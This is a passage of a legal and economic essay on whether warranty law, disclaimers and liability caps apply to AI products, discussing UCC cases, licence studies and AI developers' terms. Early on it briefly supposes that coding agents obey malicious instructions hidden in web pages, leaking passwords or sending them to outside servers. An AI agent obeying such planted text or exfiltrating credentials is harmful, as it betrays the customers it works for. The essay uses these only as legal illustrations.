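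The standard can also rise as products improve. Elvy (2023), in *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection*, notes that several courts judge merchantability by the condition of the goods at the time of sale. If most scribes make only one serious mistake per 100 notes two years from now, someone who bought a scribe today that makes three will still have no claim, but the seller will risk a claim if it sells the same version to a new customer. A court might also treat each subscription renewal as a new sale and apply the newer standard. AI products improve fast enough for this to matter within a year or so, without any change to the statute. The timing rule can also hurt buyers. If an update makes a model worse six months after the sale, the seller can reply that the defect did not exist when the customer bought it.

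The standard stays low if all the products share a fault. Suppose every coding agent on the market sometimes obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A buyer whose agent leaks a password this way will struggle to show that it was worse than the trade accepts. The buyer could answer that people in the trade constantly object to the fault, but those same people keep buying the agents. This test gives no developer a reason to fix the problem first, although once several have fixed it, the others will have to follow. It therefore puts pressure on the developers of the worst products but very little on the developers of the best, which limits its value for alignment, where many problems have yet to be solved by any developer. Negligence law is stricter on this point, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless.

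### The ordinary purposes of a do-everything model

Goods must also be fit for their ordinary purposes, so a fault that every rival product shares can still be a breach if it makes the product unfit for normal use. The goods don't have to be perfect, but Elvy cites rulings that a serious defect can be a breach even if they still work to some extent.

The test is easiest to apply to the scribe, whose purpose is to produce a note that the doctor can sign after a reasonable check. It is harder to apply to a coding agent, because customers ask for both small repairs to a website and a redesign of a bank's payment system, and the agent may be good at the first and poor at the second.

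A chatbot's ordinary purpose is hard to identify. The drafters' comments on the fitness warranty, also published by the D.C. Council, define ordinary purposes as the uses people customarily make of the goods. In their example, people generally use shoes for walking on ordinary ground, while climbing mountains is a particular purpose. People customarily use chatbots to draft emails, write code, do homework and ask about their medicines. A court could decide that the ordinary purpose is to produce readable and mostly relevant text, in which case nearly every chatbot would pass. Or it could treat each common use as an ordinary purpose, and the seller would then be warranting medical answers that it tells people not to rely on.

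A sensible middle course would be for courts to look at which uses the seller encourages. A company that advertises help with tax returns can hardly call tax an unusual use. The court would still have to decide how often the tax answers must be right, and the price would be little help because a single $20 subscription covers every use. This approach also gives sellers another reason to advertise vaguely. Agents with a narrower job would be easier to judge.

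One case suggests that the test can cover a product that performs its main function but also does something buyers object to. In *In re Carrier IQ*, buyers of mobile phones complained that software on their otherwise working phones intercepted their communications. As Elvy recounts, a federal court in California refused to dismiss the merchantability claim, reasoning that people reasonably expect to communicate without having their messages secretly intercepted and passed on. Elvy argues from this that privacy and security belong among the modern attributes of merchantable goods, and the drafters did leave the list of attributes open.

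The same reasoning could apply to a coding agent that finishes its task but copies the customer's passwords to an outside server, even if the seller never promised that it wouldn't. This is probably the best way for the law to imply a promise of aligned behaviour. But the case is only an early ruling about phones, and it depends on an expectation that nearly everybody shares, whereas people agree much less about whether an agent should stop and ask before it spends $500.

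### Promises on the label

Most AI products have no box, so the label test seems to rarely apply. Elvy argues that courts could read "label" to include a company's online promises when it sells a connected device, especially if the packaging carries a QR code linking to more information. Buyers would then not have to show that they relied on the promise, which some courts still require for an express warranty.

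A court would have to stretch the phrase "container or label" to cover a web page, though. The label test is also part of an implied warranty, which a seller can disclaim much more easily than an express one. And a label can help the seller, because a chatbot that makes a mistake still conforms to a label that reads "may make mistakes".

### Fitness for a particular purpose

The warranty of fitness depends on whether the seller had reason to know the buyer's purpose and that the buyer was relying on the seller's judgment. The buyer need not have stated either if the circumstances made them clear, but must actually have relied on that judgment.

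A small software firm that signs up online for access to a model will rarely qualify for this warranty. It picks the model by name from a menu, writes its own instructions and sends requests from its own program through an API (application programming interface). It speaks to nobody at the developer, which has no reason to know that the firm is building, say, a tool for vets. The firm's later requests would reveal its purpose, but too late, because the warranty depends on what the seller had reason to know when the parties made the contract. A question on the sign-up form about what the firm is building could give the developer that knowledge, but the firm would still have chosen the model by itself. The drafters thought that a buyer who insists on a particular brand is not relying on the seller's judgment, and choosing from a menu comes close to that.

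A hospital group that buys a scribe may be in a much better position. Say it tells the vendor that it needs notes from children's appointments, which are often in a mix of Spanish and English. The vendor's engineers choose the model, write its instructions and test it on recorded appointments. The vendor knows the purpose, and the hospital is relying on the vendor's judgment, so the warranty probably arises even if the contract names the underlying model by brand. It would cover bilingual children's appointments specifically, so it would be much more demanding than merchantability. The hospital would weaken its claim if its own IT department specified the model and the instructions.

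It is less clear who bears the risk if using the scribe breaches a privacy law. When the buyer's purpose includes complying with a law, the drafters left that question to the circumstances of each deal. The model's developer would usually owe no fitness warranty if it supplied the vendor through the same API as everybody else.

In a lawsuit in the Delaware courts, a company called Arrive made allegations that resemble the hospital's story. Arrive bought an internet-based telephone system from Talkdesk. It alleged that it had described the capabilities it needed, that Talkdesk's representatives had said the company could provide them, and that it chose Talkdesk over other vendors because of those assurances. But Arrive had signed a subscription agreement, and section 2-315 applies to goods.

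### Goods and licences

Braucher, in *Contracting Out of Article 2 Using a "License" Label*, separates the issue of whether a software transaction is a sale from the issue of whether its subject is goods. Both arise whenever a court considers applying Article 2 to software. Article 2 defines goods as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. Software fits this definition awkwardly, but most courts have accepted it as goods.

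In the Ninth Circuit's *RRX Industries, Inc. v. Lab-Con, Inc.* (1985), a supplier had installed software in a company's medical laboratories and could not fix the bugs. The contract also covered training, repairs and upgrades. The appeals court held that these services were incidental to the sale of the software package, so the system was a good. It added that software packages vary with the customer's needs and that courts should decide each case on its facts.

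The Third Circuit reached the same result in *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp.* (1991), although the company arguing for Article 2 in that case was trying to escape liability. Advent had agreed to supply Unisys with a document management system, and a jury awarded it $4,550,000 after Unisys ended the arrangement. Unisys argued that the software was goods and that Article 2 made the agreement unenforceable because the documents named no quantity. The appeals court agreed that software is a good but rejected the argument about quantity, and it ordered a new trial on the contract claim. It compared software to an orchestra's performance, which is not itself a good but becomes one when recorded on a compact disc. By that reasoning, access to a model that never leaves the developer's servers looks more like admission to a live performance than the purchase of a good.

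Custom work makes a contract look more like one for services. In *Rottner v. AVG*, the court treated PC TuneUp, a consumer program, as goods partly because AVG had not built it to the customer's specifications, according to *Warranty Disclaimer in PC TuneUp's EULA Fails* (2013). An earlier Wisconsin court had found that a contract for custom software was mainly for services, since nearly all the cost was labour. More custom work by the vendor's engineers would therefore strengthen the hospital group's claim that it relied on their judgment but weaken its claim that it bought goods.

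Licences raise a separate problem, because a sale under Article 2 passes title and a licence does not. Fortnow and Kim observe that companies increasingly license their software rather than sell it. Courts disagree about whether the UCC applies to software licences. A federal appeals court applied it to one in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* in 1996, while a federal court in Washington wrote in 2010 that most authority was against doing so. Braucher argues that the word "license" should not be enough to take a software product out of Article 2. That seems right for a program that a customer pays for once and keeps, but less convincing for a subscription that ends when payments stop.

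### AI reached over the internet

Most customers use an AI model by sending requests to the developer's computers, and never receive a copy of the model. The closest case is probably *Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc* (2022), in which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin considered ordinary software that the university used through a web browser.

A bug in Kuali's program counted some entries twice in Marquette's application for a federal grant, which put the budget over the $3,750,000 maximum. The agency rejected the application, and Marquette sued for nearly $4.5 million. Its contract with Kuali limited the remedy for breach of warranty to ending the contract and getting back any prepaid fees, so Marquette needed Article 2 to have a chance of recovering more.

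Courts usually deal with mixed contracts by asking whether goods or services were the predominant purpose. Gottlieb (2015), in *Installation Failure*, describes this as the routine approach to software contracts, and Martin (2025), in *Sales 2024 Cases*, shows that courts still use it. The Wisconsin court considered five factors:

- **The language of the contract** modestly favoured services, because Kuali gave access for a limited time and transferred nothing permanently.
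- **The nature of Kuali's business** favoured goods, because nobody would have wanted the services without the software.
- **The relative value of the goods and services** strongly favoured services. Kuali's software was available almost free, so the $37,000 a year had to be mainly for hosting and maintenance.
- **The parties' circumstances** also strongly favoured services, because Marquette lacked the staff and equipment to run the software itself.
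- **The main objective of the contract** favoured neither side.

The court concluded that the contract was mainly for services and that the UCC did not apply. Marquette recovered nothing.

The decision applies almost exactly to hosting companies that charge customers to run AI models anyone can download. The model is free and the customer pays for computing, as Marquette did. When a developer keeps its model private, customers can't get it anywhere else and are arguably paying for the model itself, which would weaken the factor that mattered most in *Marquette*. But these customers still get no copy, pay by the month or by the amount of text, and lose access when they stop paying, so a court would probably call this a service too. The ruling comes from one trial court applying Wisconsin law, and another court could disagree. *Time-limited SaaS subscriptions are not 'sales of goods'* (Riley,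 2024) reports that England's High Court has taken a similar view of time-limited software subscriptions.

In 2022 the bodies responsible for the UCC approved amendments on mixed transactions. The amendments take effect only in states that enact them. As Elvy explains, Article 2 applies to the whole transaction if goods predominate, although other law may govern parts unrelated to the goods. If goods don't predominate, the Article 2 provisions that relate mainly to the goods still apply to them. Under the older test, a buyer whose contract was mainly for services could lose the implied warranties altogether.

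The improvement for AI is small. Suppose a clinic buys a scribe that consists of a $200 microphone and a $5,000 yearly subscription to the model that writes the notes. Under the amendments, the microphone carries a warranty of merchantability, but the model probably doesn't, even though it is the part likely to put a false symptom in the notes. In a 2017 case about toys with online features, a federal court in Illinois rejected a merchantability claim because the alleged defect was in the online service rather than the toy. The amendments also cover only a "single transaction", so a company may be able to keep its online service outside Article 2 by using a separate agreement for it. Elvy would prefer a functional test, which would extend Article 2 to the software and services if the device can't fully work without them. That test would cover the clinic's model, but it wouldn't help somebody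 who buys access to a model without a device.

Judges can also apply the UCC by analogy to transactions it does not strictly cover, as they have often done with leases. Fortnow and Kim quote a 1986 decision in which the judge refused to give in to "the tyranny of labels". A court could take this approach to AI, since a firm that rents access to an invoice system wants the same thing from it as a firm that buys a copy. But no court has to, so a buyer can't rely on it when negotiating a price.

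The case for applying Article 2's warranties is therefore strongest for AI built into a car or a robot, and next strongest for a model that customers pay for and run on their own computers. Fortnow and Kim think that standalone AI software falls outside the definition of goods because it is intangible, but most courts have not taken that view of ordinary software. The case is weakest for AI accessed over the internet, which is how most people use it.

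### Reasonable care in service contracts

When Article 2 doesn't apply, contract law usually requires the provider of a service to perform it with reasonable care and skill. This duty is weaker because it concerns how the provider worked rather than what the customer got. Suppose the invoice company promised no particular accuracy, and its system reads 96% of invoices correctly while most rivals manage 99%. If the system counts as goods, the wholesaler can argue that it falls below the standard of the trade. If it counts as a service, the wholesaler must show that the company did something a competent provider would not have done, such as skipping tests or ignoring complaints.

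The two duties may be closer in practice. Elvy proposes nine factors for deciding whether a connected device is fit for its ordinary purpose, including whether the company kept testing its systems, fixed known weaknesses promptly and trained its staff in data security. Most of these factors concern the company's conduct, which would be easier for a court to assess than the device's security. But a court that relied heavily on them would turn merchantability into something like negligence.

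Calling the contract a service can even help the buyer in one respect. Wisconsin bars negligence claims for purely financial loss under contracts for goods, but not under contracts for services. The rule therefore did not bar Marquette's negligence claim, but the claim still failed because the contract excluded lost revenue and consequential damages under any legal theory.

Some states and law reformers have gone further than requiring reasonable care. Texas courts imply a warranty in services that repair or modify existing tangible goods or property, though the owner of a damaged program would have to persuade them that code qualifies. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law on software licences, includes a warranty of merchantability for some software, but only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. The American Law Institute's non-binding principles for software contracts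 propose a warranty against hidden material defects and would not let sellers disclaim it.

### The lack of rulings on generative AI

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied the warranty of merchantability to a generative AI model. The leading chatbot lawsuits rely on other legal theories. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company whose chatbots he had been using. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, so strict product liability did not apply (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

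Later lawsuits against OpenAI follow the same pattern. The National Law Review lists strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breach of state consumer laws among the theories that plaintiffs are using against chatbot companies. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes a continuing dispute over whether chatbots are products or services that deliver speech. If a court ruled that a chatbot is a product under tort law, that would help a warranty claimant argue that it is also a good. It would not settle the question, because tort and warranty law have different definitions and purposes.

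These families are suing over deaths and injuries, for which tort law is the natural route. Businesses that lose money have more reason to claim a breach of merchantability, but they may lose even if the court agrees that the software is goods. The buyer in the PC TuneUp case won that argument, but LexBlog reports that he still lost his merchantability claim because AVG had conspicuously disclaimed the warranty.

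## How software sellers came to disclaim almost everything

Software sellers usually have several protections besides the kind of disclaimer that defeated the PC TuneUp buyer's claim. A claimant who gets past the disclaimer may still face a refund clause, an exclusion of consequential damages, a liability cap and an arbitration clause.

Suppose a small building firm pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, for an AI assistant that prepares quotes. The assistant leaves the steel beams out of a quote for an extension, the customer accepts the quote, and the firm loses $20,000 on the job.

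### "As is"

Under Section 2-316 of the UCC, which Massachusetts has enacted (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 2-316*), a seller can exclude the implied warranties in several ways. The seller can disclaim the warranty of merchantability by naming it, conspicuously if the disclaimer is in writing, and the warranty of fitness in a conspicuous written term. Selling the product "as is" or "with all faults" normally excludes both.

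According to the official comments published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the drafters wanted to protect buyers from unexpected disclaimers. A term is conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it, and Fortnow and Kim note that capital letters and contrasting type both help make a term conspicuous. That is why so many software disclaimers are in capitals.

A buyer can also lose some implied warranty protection by taking a free trial. A buyer who examined the goods as fully as it wanted before the contract, or refused to examine them, has no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. If the building firm tried the assistant free for a month, the seller could argue that a few test quotes would have exposed the problem. That argument is much weaker if the assistant drops an item from only one quote in 500. Trade custom can also exclude implied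 warranties, which is a risk for buyers in an industry where nearly every contract disclaims them.

None of this removes a specific promise in the contract itself. If the building firm's contract includes the sentence "Every quote includes all the materials on your list", the firm still has a claim, and the next question is what it can recover.

### Refunds and consequential losses

Section 2-719, *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy* (New York State Senate), lets a seller limit the buyer to a refund, or to repair or replacement. The contract must expressly make this the only remedy, or the buyer can claim ordinary damages instead. The buyer also gets the ordinary remedies back if the limited one fails "of its essential purpose", for instance because the seller promised only repairs and never managed to make them.

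Replacement was a reasonable remedy when software came on disks, because the seller could exchange a scratched disk for a good one. A replacement copy of an AI model would make the same mistakes, so a buyer could argue that the remedy had failed. A refund is harder to challenge, because the seller can nearly always pay it.

The seller can also exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court will not enforce it. The law presumes that such an exclusion is unconscionable if a consumer product injures somebody, but not if the loss is commercial. The building firm's $20,000 is a commercial loss that followed from using the quote, so the exclusion would normally prevent the firm from recovering it. The firm could then claim only the difference between the assistant's promised and actual value, which can hardly be more than the $240 subscription.

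FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* describes a split among courts over whether the exclusion of consequential damages also fails when the limited remedy fails, even in licences between sophisticated businesses. Sellers' lawyers therefore have good reason to draft the two terms separately.

### The liability cap

OpenAI's terms in August 2023, which Fortnow and Kim analysed, capped the company's total liability at whatever the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that was more. Under the same cap, the building firm would recover:

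min($20,000, max($240, $100)) = $240

The $240 is 1.2% of the firm's loss, and OpenAI would owe the same amount if the missing beams had cost the firm $2 million. If the firm had subscribed for only three months, it would have paid $60 and would recover $100. The cap applied to OpenAI's total liability, so a second bad quote might add nothing to what the firm could recover.

For a customer this small, the cap makes the exclusion of consequential damages almost unnecessary. The exclusion matters more to large customers. If a company pays $600,000 a year and loses $500,000 in profits, the loss is within its cap, but the exclusion still prevents the company from recovering it.

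### Arbitration and class-action waivers

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class-action waiver stops customers from combining their claims. Both applied to OpenAI's users in 2023 unless they opted out through an online form within 30 days. Fortnow and Kim thought the form was simple but doubted that many users would read far enough to learn about it.

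If 5,000 customers each had a $240 claim, together they would be owed $1.2 million, which might well interest a lawyer. If each pursued the claim alone, most would spend more than $240 worth of time on it. Arbitrators' decisions are also usually private and don't bind later courts. This may be one reason there are still no rulings on the merchantability of generative AI.

### From Step-Saver to Mortenson

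Courts did not always enforce terms like these. In the Third Circuit case *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), Step-Saver, which assembled computer systems for doctors' and lawyers' offices, had bought 142 copies of an operating program from The Software Link. The seller's staff had allegedly said that the program worked with 90% of off-the-shelf software for MS-DOS, the standard operating system for IBM-compatible computers. Step-Saver's customers began complaining almost immediately, and at least twelve sued it.

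Step-Saver had ordered the program by telephone, about twenty copies at a time, and The Software Link had promised to ship them. No disclaimer came up in the calls or appeared on the invoices. But the licence on the box disclaimed every warranty except one on the disks, excluded all damages, and included an entire-agreement clause. The trial judge treated the licence as the whole contract and excluded evidence of the seller's earlier promises.

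The appeals court reversed that decision. It treated the printed terms as proposed additions to a deal the companies had already made. Under section 2-207 of the UCC, such additions do not become part of a contract between merchants if they would materially alter it. The court held that neither the disclaimer nor the entire-agreement clause was part of the contract, and it sent the warranty claims back to the trial judge. The facts were unusually favorable to Step-Saver, which had twice refused to sign agreements with similar terms while The Software Link kept selling to it.

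Five years later, the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold a version for personal use at about $150 and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the personal version and resold the data online, which the licence inside the box prohibited. The court enforced the licence. The outside of the box mentioned it, and the software displayed it on screen and would not run until the user accepted it. A buyer who disliked the terms could return the product for a refund.

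*ProCD* was a dispute about what the buyer could do with the data, and nobody claimed the product was faulty, but Judge Easterbrook's reasoning covered warranties too. He pointed out that people often pay before they see detailed terms, as with insurance policies and airline tickets. A radio's warranty may be on a leaflet in the box, and the buyer would lose it if terms seen after payment never counted. He also worried that software sold without any terms would carry a broad warranty and full liability for consequential damages, which would "drive prices through the ceiling".

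In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court of Washington applied this approach to a faulty product and a large loss. Mortenson, a nationwide construction contractor, had used Timberline's bidding software since at least 1990 to compare subcontractors' prices and find the cheapest combination. In July 1993 it ordered eight copies of a new version through a local dealer, using a purchase order that contained no terms limiting liability.

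In December, Mortenson used the software to bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program displayed the error message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times on the day of the bid, but Mortenson submitted it anyway. After winning the contract, Mortenson discovered that its bid was about $1.95 million too low. The construction magazine ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* puts the whole bid at $70 million, so the error was a little under 3%.

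After Mortenson sued, an internal Timberline memo emerged. It was dated 26 May 1993, almost seven weeks before the purchase order, and described a bug that caused "two rather obscure problems" when four conditions occurred together. The writer did not consider it a major problem. Other customers had apparently encountered the bug, and some had received a newer version of the software. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that the four conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

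Timberline relied on its licence, which excluded consequential damages and capped its liability at the licence fee. The licence was on every diskette pouch and inside the cover of the manuals. Mortenson said the dealer had opened the packages and installed the software, so nobody at Mortenson's office had seen the terms. The court accepted this for the purposes of the appeal but ruled against Mortenson, seven to two. The majority held that using the software counted as agreeing to the licence, whether or not Mortenson had read it. The court also relied on the companies' earlier dealings and on undisputed evidence that such licences were standard throughout the industry.

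Mortenson also argued that the limit was unconscionable because Timberline had not told it about the defect. The majority replied that a court must judge a term's fairness when the parties make the contract, and that a hidden defect discovered later does not make the term unfair. It contrasted Timberline's clause with a far less fair one, a computer company's arbitration clause that made consumers pay $4,000 in advance, half of it non-refundable. The court added that its reasoning applied especially to "an innovative product such as software".

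Justice Sanders, joined by Justice Alexander, dissented. He argued that the contract was complete when the dealer signed Mortenson's purchase order, and that the licence was only a proposal to change it. If Timberline considered the limit essential, it could have insisted on it before shipping. He would have sent the case back to decide whether Mortenson had ever agreed to the change.

The dissent better describes how the two companies made their deal, but it would help few buyers of AI. An online service can show its terms before anyone pays, so the timing problem in *Step-Saver* seldom arises. It may still arise when a company changes its terms later. OpenAI's 2023 terms allowed it to do this by posting a new version and to treat customers who kept using the service as having agreed. A court that followed *Step-Saver* might refuse to treat continued use as consent, but one that followed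 *Mortenson* might well accept it.

*Mortenson* does not settle what happens when a seller deliberately hides a serious defect. Timberline's memo described the bug as minor. Mortenson tried to add tort claims only after it had lost in the trial court, and the court refused to let it add them. Even without the licence, Mortenson would have had to explain why it submitted a bid after 19 error messages.

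### UCITA

While courts were deciding these cases, the two bodies behind the UCC were trying to write a statute for software. Their draft, Article 2B, failed to win the American Law Institute's support, mainly because it seemed too friendly to sellers, according to the law professor Marotta-Wurgler in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* The other body, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, went ahead alone and in July 1999 approved the rules as a separate model law, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA).

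Many academics and consumer advocates opposed UCITA, and only Maryland and Virginia enacted it. One of their most serious objections was that it enforced terms buyers could see only after paying, which they feared would encourage sellers to hide harsh terms.

UCITA's defeat changed less than its opponents might have hoped, because sellers in Washington got the rule they wanted without the statute. In *Mortenson*, decided ten months after the commissioners approved UCITA, the court adopted UCITA's theory of "layered contracts", in which the parties agree first and some of the terms arrive later. The court cited UCITA as evidence that this had become the majority view.

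### What the licences say and who reads them

In *What's in a Standard Form Contract?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2007) compared 647 software licences with the legal rules that apply when a contract doesn't address an issue. Almost every licence was, overall, more favourable to the seller than those rules. Larger companies had more one-sided terms, and so did younger companies compared with older ones of the same size. Businesses got much the same terms as the general public, so a "business" plan may not give a small firm better legal protection.

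One defence of such contracts is that a few careful customers can protect everyone else. If enough shoppers read the terms and avoid the bad ones, a seller that can't tell careful shoppers from careless ones will offer decent terms to all. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested this by following 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it. A company could lose all of these shoppers with little effect on its sales.

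In 2009 the American Law Institute approved a set of principles for software contracts that tried to get more buyers to read the terms through disclosure. Sellers were to make their terms available before purchase and, if they sold online, have buyers click "I agree" beside the text. Marotta-Wurgler tested whether this would help with a month of browsing data from 47,399 households that visited 81 software retailers. An "I agree" box raised readership by only about 0.36 percentage points over a link at the bottom of the page. The average licence was about 2,300 words long, and she counted anyone who kept it open for one second as a reader, but the overall rate was still between 0.1% and 1%.

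She estimated that ten to a hundred times as many people would have to read the terms before careful readers could plausibly influence sellers. She also found that, among 515 software sellers, those that revealed their terms only after payment had terms no more one-sided than the rest. This didn't support the fear behind much of the opposition to UCITA. Late disclosure may be unfair to a buyer like Mortenson, but earlier disclosure probably wouldn't have produced better terms.

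Competition doesn't seem to improve licence terms either. In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit argued that competition protects consumers better than judges can, because a rival can always offer better terms. Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, examined the same 647 licences and found little evidence that sellers with more market power used harsher terms. So monopoly is probably not the cause of one-sided licences, but buyers can't count on competition to fix them, because sellers have little reason to compete on terms that almost nobody reads.

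These studies cover ordinary software, mostly from the 2000s, and people may read the terms more carefully when they buy an AI system for important work. A hospital's lawyers will read the contract, but someone who signs up for a chatbot at home, or a builder with a $20 subscription, has no more reason to read it than the shoppers in these studies had.

### AI developers' terms

When AI developers began selling to the public, they adopted the same terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded most types of damages. According to the paper's text, all five also capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price paid, but its table shows a cap for only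 four.

Many of the developers also required customers to indemnify them, which means paying the developer's costs if somebody else sues it. Most of these clauses applied if the customer had broken the developer's terms, but Anthropic's required a business that used its models through the API to cover essentially any claim connected with that use, even if the business had broken no rule. Such a clause is the reverse of a warranty, because it can make the customer pay for the seller's failures. If the model misread a supplier's invoice and the supplier sued the developer, the business using the model could have to cover the developer's costs.

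The institute was responding to an argument about the EU's AI Act, which was then under negotiation. Some people wanted to regulate only the businesses that put AI into products, reasoning that these businesses would then demand guarantees from developers. The institute replied that developers were offering none and that small businesses lacked the power to insist on them. Under warranty law, a deployer faces the same difficulty whenever it tries to pass the cost of a broken promise back to the developer.

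Fortnow and Kim compared OpenAI's terms with those for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and for Google Sheets. Amazon disclaimed warranties in its general conditions and capped claims about a device at its price or $50, whichever was greater. Google supplied Sheets "as is", with a cap of $200 or the fees paid. Google's disclaimer was mostly a formality, since spreadsheets rarely miscalculate, but ChatGPT was making significant errors at the time, as OpenAI's terms acknowledged. Because the two disclaimers were almost identical, a customer who read both contracts carefully would have learned little about which product was more reliable.

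By one account, "as is" clauses were common for free services and test versions but much less common for paid products. That may be true of paid products generally, but paid software has long come with disclaimers. AI in 2023 was unusual because companies were selling a product they openly described as unreliable.

Developers revise their terms often, so a customer with a claim needs the version that applied when the loss occurred. The warnings ICLE collected in 2026 suggest that developers' approach to accuracy in their terms has not changed much. Large customers can sometimes negotiate exceptions to the standard terms, and some statutes override parts of those terms for consumers.

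### The case for disclaimers

Sellers have serious reasons for limiting their liability. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose model that never makes a mistake, and the developer can't predict whether a customer will use an answer to settle a bet or to price a hospital. In *Mortenson*, the Supreme Court of Washington quoted the official view that an exclusion of consequential damages merely allocates "unknown or undeterminable risks".

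The customer usually knows much more than the developer about its own potential losses. The developer sees a building firm only as another $20 subscription, but the firm knows that a steel beam missing from a quote would cost it $20,000. The firm can also check the quote, add a margin for errors or buy insurance.

Disclaimers also keep prices lower. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to the assistant at $240 a year, and ten of them are builders who each lose $20,000 because of its mistakes. If the seller had to pay for those losses, it would need another $200,000, which would add $200 to each subscription and raise the price to $440. The other 990 subscribers, who mostly use the assistant to write emails, would be paying for the builders' protection. Some would cancel, and the price for everyone else would have to rise again. This is the best argument for disclaimers, and it is strongest for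 cheap products with many different uses.

### Replies

Sellers can warrant software even if errors are unavoidable, because a warranty need not promise perfection. In *Step-Saver*, a founder of The Software Link testified that complete compatibility between programs was almost impossible. The Third Circuit distinguished this from the practical compatibility that the sales staff had promised, where two products work together almost every time. An AI developer can likewise promise 96% accuracy, if its tests support that figure, instead of disclaiming all responsibility for accuracy.

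Customers may know how much an error would cost them, but the seller usually knows better how often errors happen and what triggers them. A customer needs to know both to decide how much checking or insurance to pay for. Mortenson knew what a low bid would cost, but only Timberline knew about the bug. A one-line warning about the four conditions that triggered it might have saved Mortenson $1.95 million and would have cost Timberline almost nothing. This gap in knowledge may be wider with AI, because the developer can see failures across millions of conversations while each customer sees only its own.

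The price argument assumes that customers notice what they are giving up. If 998 or 999 shoppers in every 1,000 never open the licence, a seller can't attract many of them by offering a better one, and those shoppers can't tell whether a low price comes from efficiency or from missing protection. The cross-subsidy is real, but a seller could avoid it by offering two plans. The emailers could pay $240 with no warranty, and the builders could pay more for a promise about quotes. The seller in *ProCD* charged businesses and consumers different prices for the same data.

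Disclaimers can also keep the seller ignorant. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, point out that a company finds out what a warranty costs only by offering one. In a simple version of their model, a warranty is worth $20 a year to each customer, who will pay that much more for it. It costs the seller $4 per customer if claims turn out to be rare and $44 if they turn out to be common, and each is equally likely. The expected cost is $24, so a seller that looks only one year ahead will disclaim the warranty. But a seller that offers it for a year learns the true cost. It can then drop the warranty if claims are common, or keep it and earn $16 per customer if they are rare. Over two years, the expected gain per customer is:

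($20 − $24) + ½ × ($20 − $4) = $4

A seller that disclaims a warranty never learns that the warranty might have been profitable. One study tested this idea by following the licences of 264 software firms from 2003 to 2010. In its preliminary results, firms that had offered such terms were more likely to revise them later than firms that had not. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the revisions favoured customers. An AI developer can learn much about its error rate from testing, without promising anything. But testing is much less useful for finding out what the errors cost customers, which the developer would learn from warranty claims.

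Fortnow and Kim go furthest. They propose that courts refuse to enforce standard terms for AI products, except those on how customers may use the products, and that developers be strictly liable for malfunctions until there is specific regulation. This would remove the caps and exclusions that made Mortenson's claim worthless. It would also expose the seller of a $20 subscription to each customer's full loss, however large, and they don't explain how a small developer would price that risk.

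The American Law Institute's warranty against hidden material defects is a narrower rule that would deal with the worst feature of *Mortenson*. Sellers could not disclaim it, but it covers only defects they know about. Marotta-Wurgler mentions it as one of the few places where the institute's principles regulate the terms themselves. Sellers could still disclaim errors they don't know about, so the rule largely avoids the objection about unpredictable losses. Timberline would probably have argued that its bug was too obscure to be material, and a court would have had to decide whether that was true of an error that could distort a $70 million bid. A developer could also comply by publishing the defect in a system card instead of fixing it, though the building firm would then at least know to check its quotes for missing beams.

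## How liability for failures changes spending on reliability

Under OpenAI's 2023 cap, the building firm would have recovered 1.2% of its loss. A developer that pays for so little of the damage has little reason to spend money preventing it. Economists have studied warranties since at least the 1970s, but not all of their theories imply that a warranty makes the product better.

### Why sellers give warranties

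The simplest theory treats a warranty as insurance. Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, starts with a product whose failure rate nobody can change. Suppose a builder has a 1% chance each year of losing $20,000 because software produces a faulty quote. The average loss is $200 a year, but a builder who can't afford to lose $20,000 may pay $250 a year to avoid the risk, and a seller with thousands of customers can profit at that price. The warranty makes the builder better off without reducing the number of mistakes the software makes.

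A warranty can also signal quality, because it costs a seller less if its product rarely fails. Suppose one developer's assistant costs $100 per customer to provide and fails 1% of customers, while a rival's costs $80 and fails 5%. Each failure costs the customer $1,000. Buyers can't tell the two apart, so without warranties the rival wins on price. If both promise full compensation, the better developer breaks even at $110 per customer and the rival at $130. The better developer can undercut the rival only if the promised payment exceeds $500 per failure, so if payments were capped below that, the rival would still win on price.

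The economist Michael Spence's theory of warranties as signals of quality assumes buyers already know that better products tend to carry bigger warranties. Grossman (1981) drops this assumption in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He argues that buyers should assume the worst when a seller stays silent about quality, and should likewise treat anything less than a full warranty, even from a monopolist, as a sign that the seller expects breakdowns. By that logic, customers should have assumed the worst about every AI product sold "as is", but most never read the terms.

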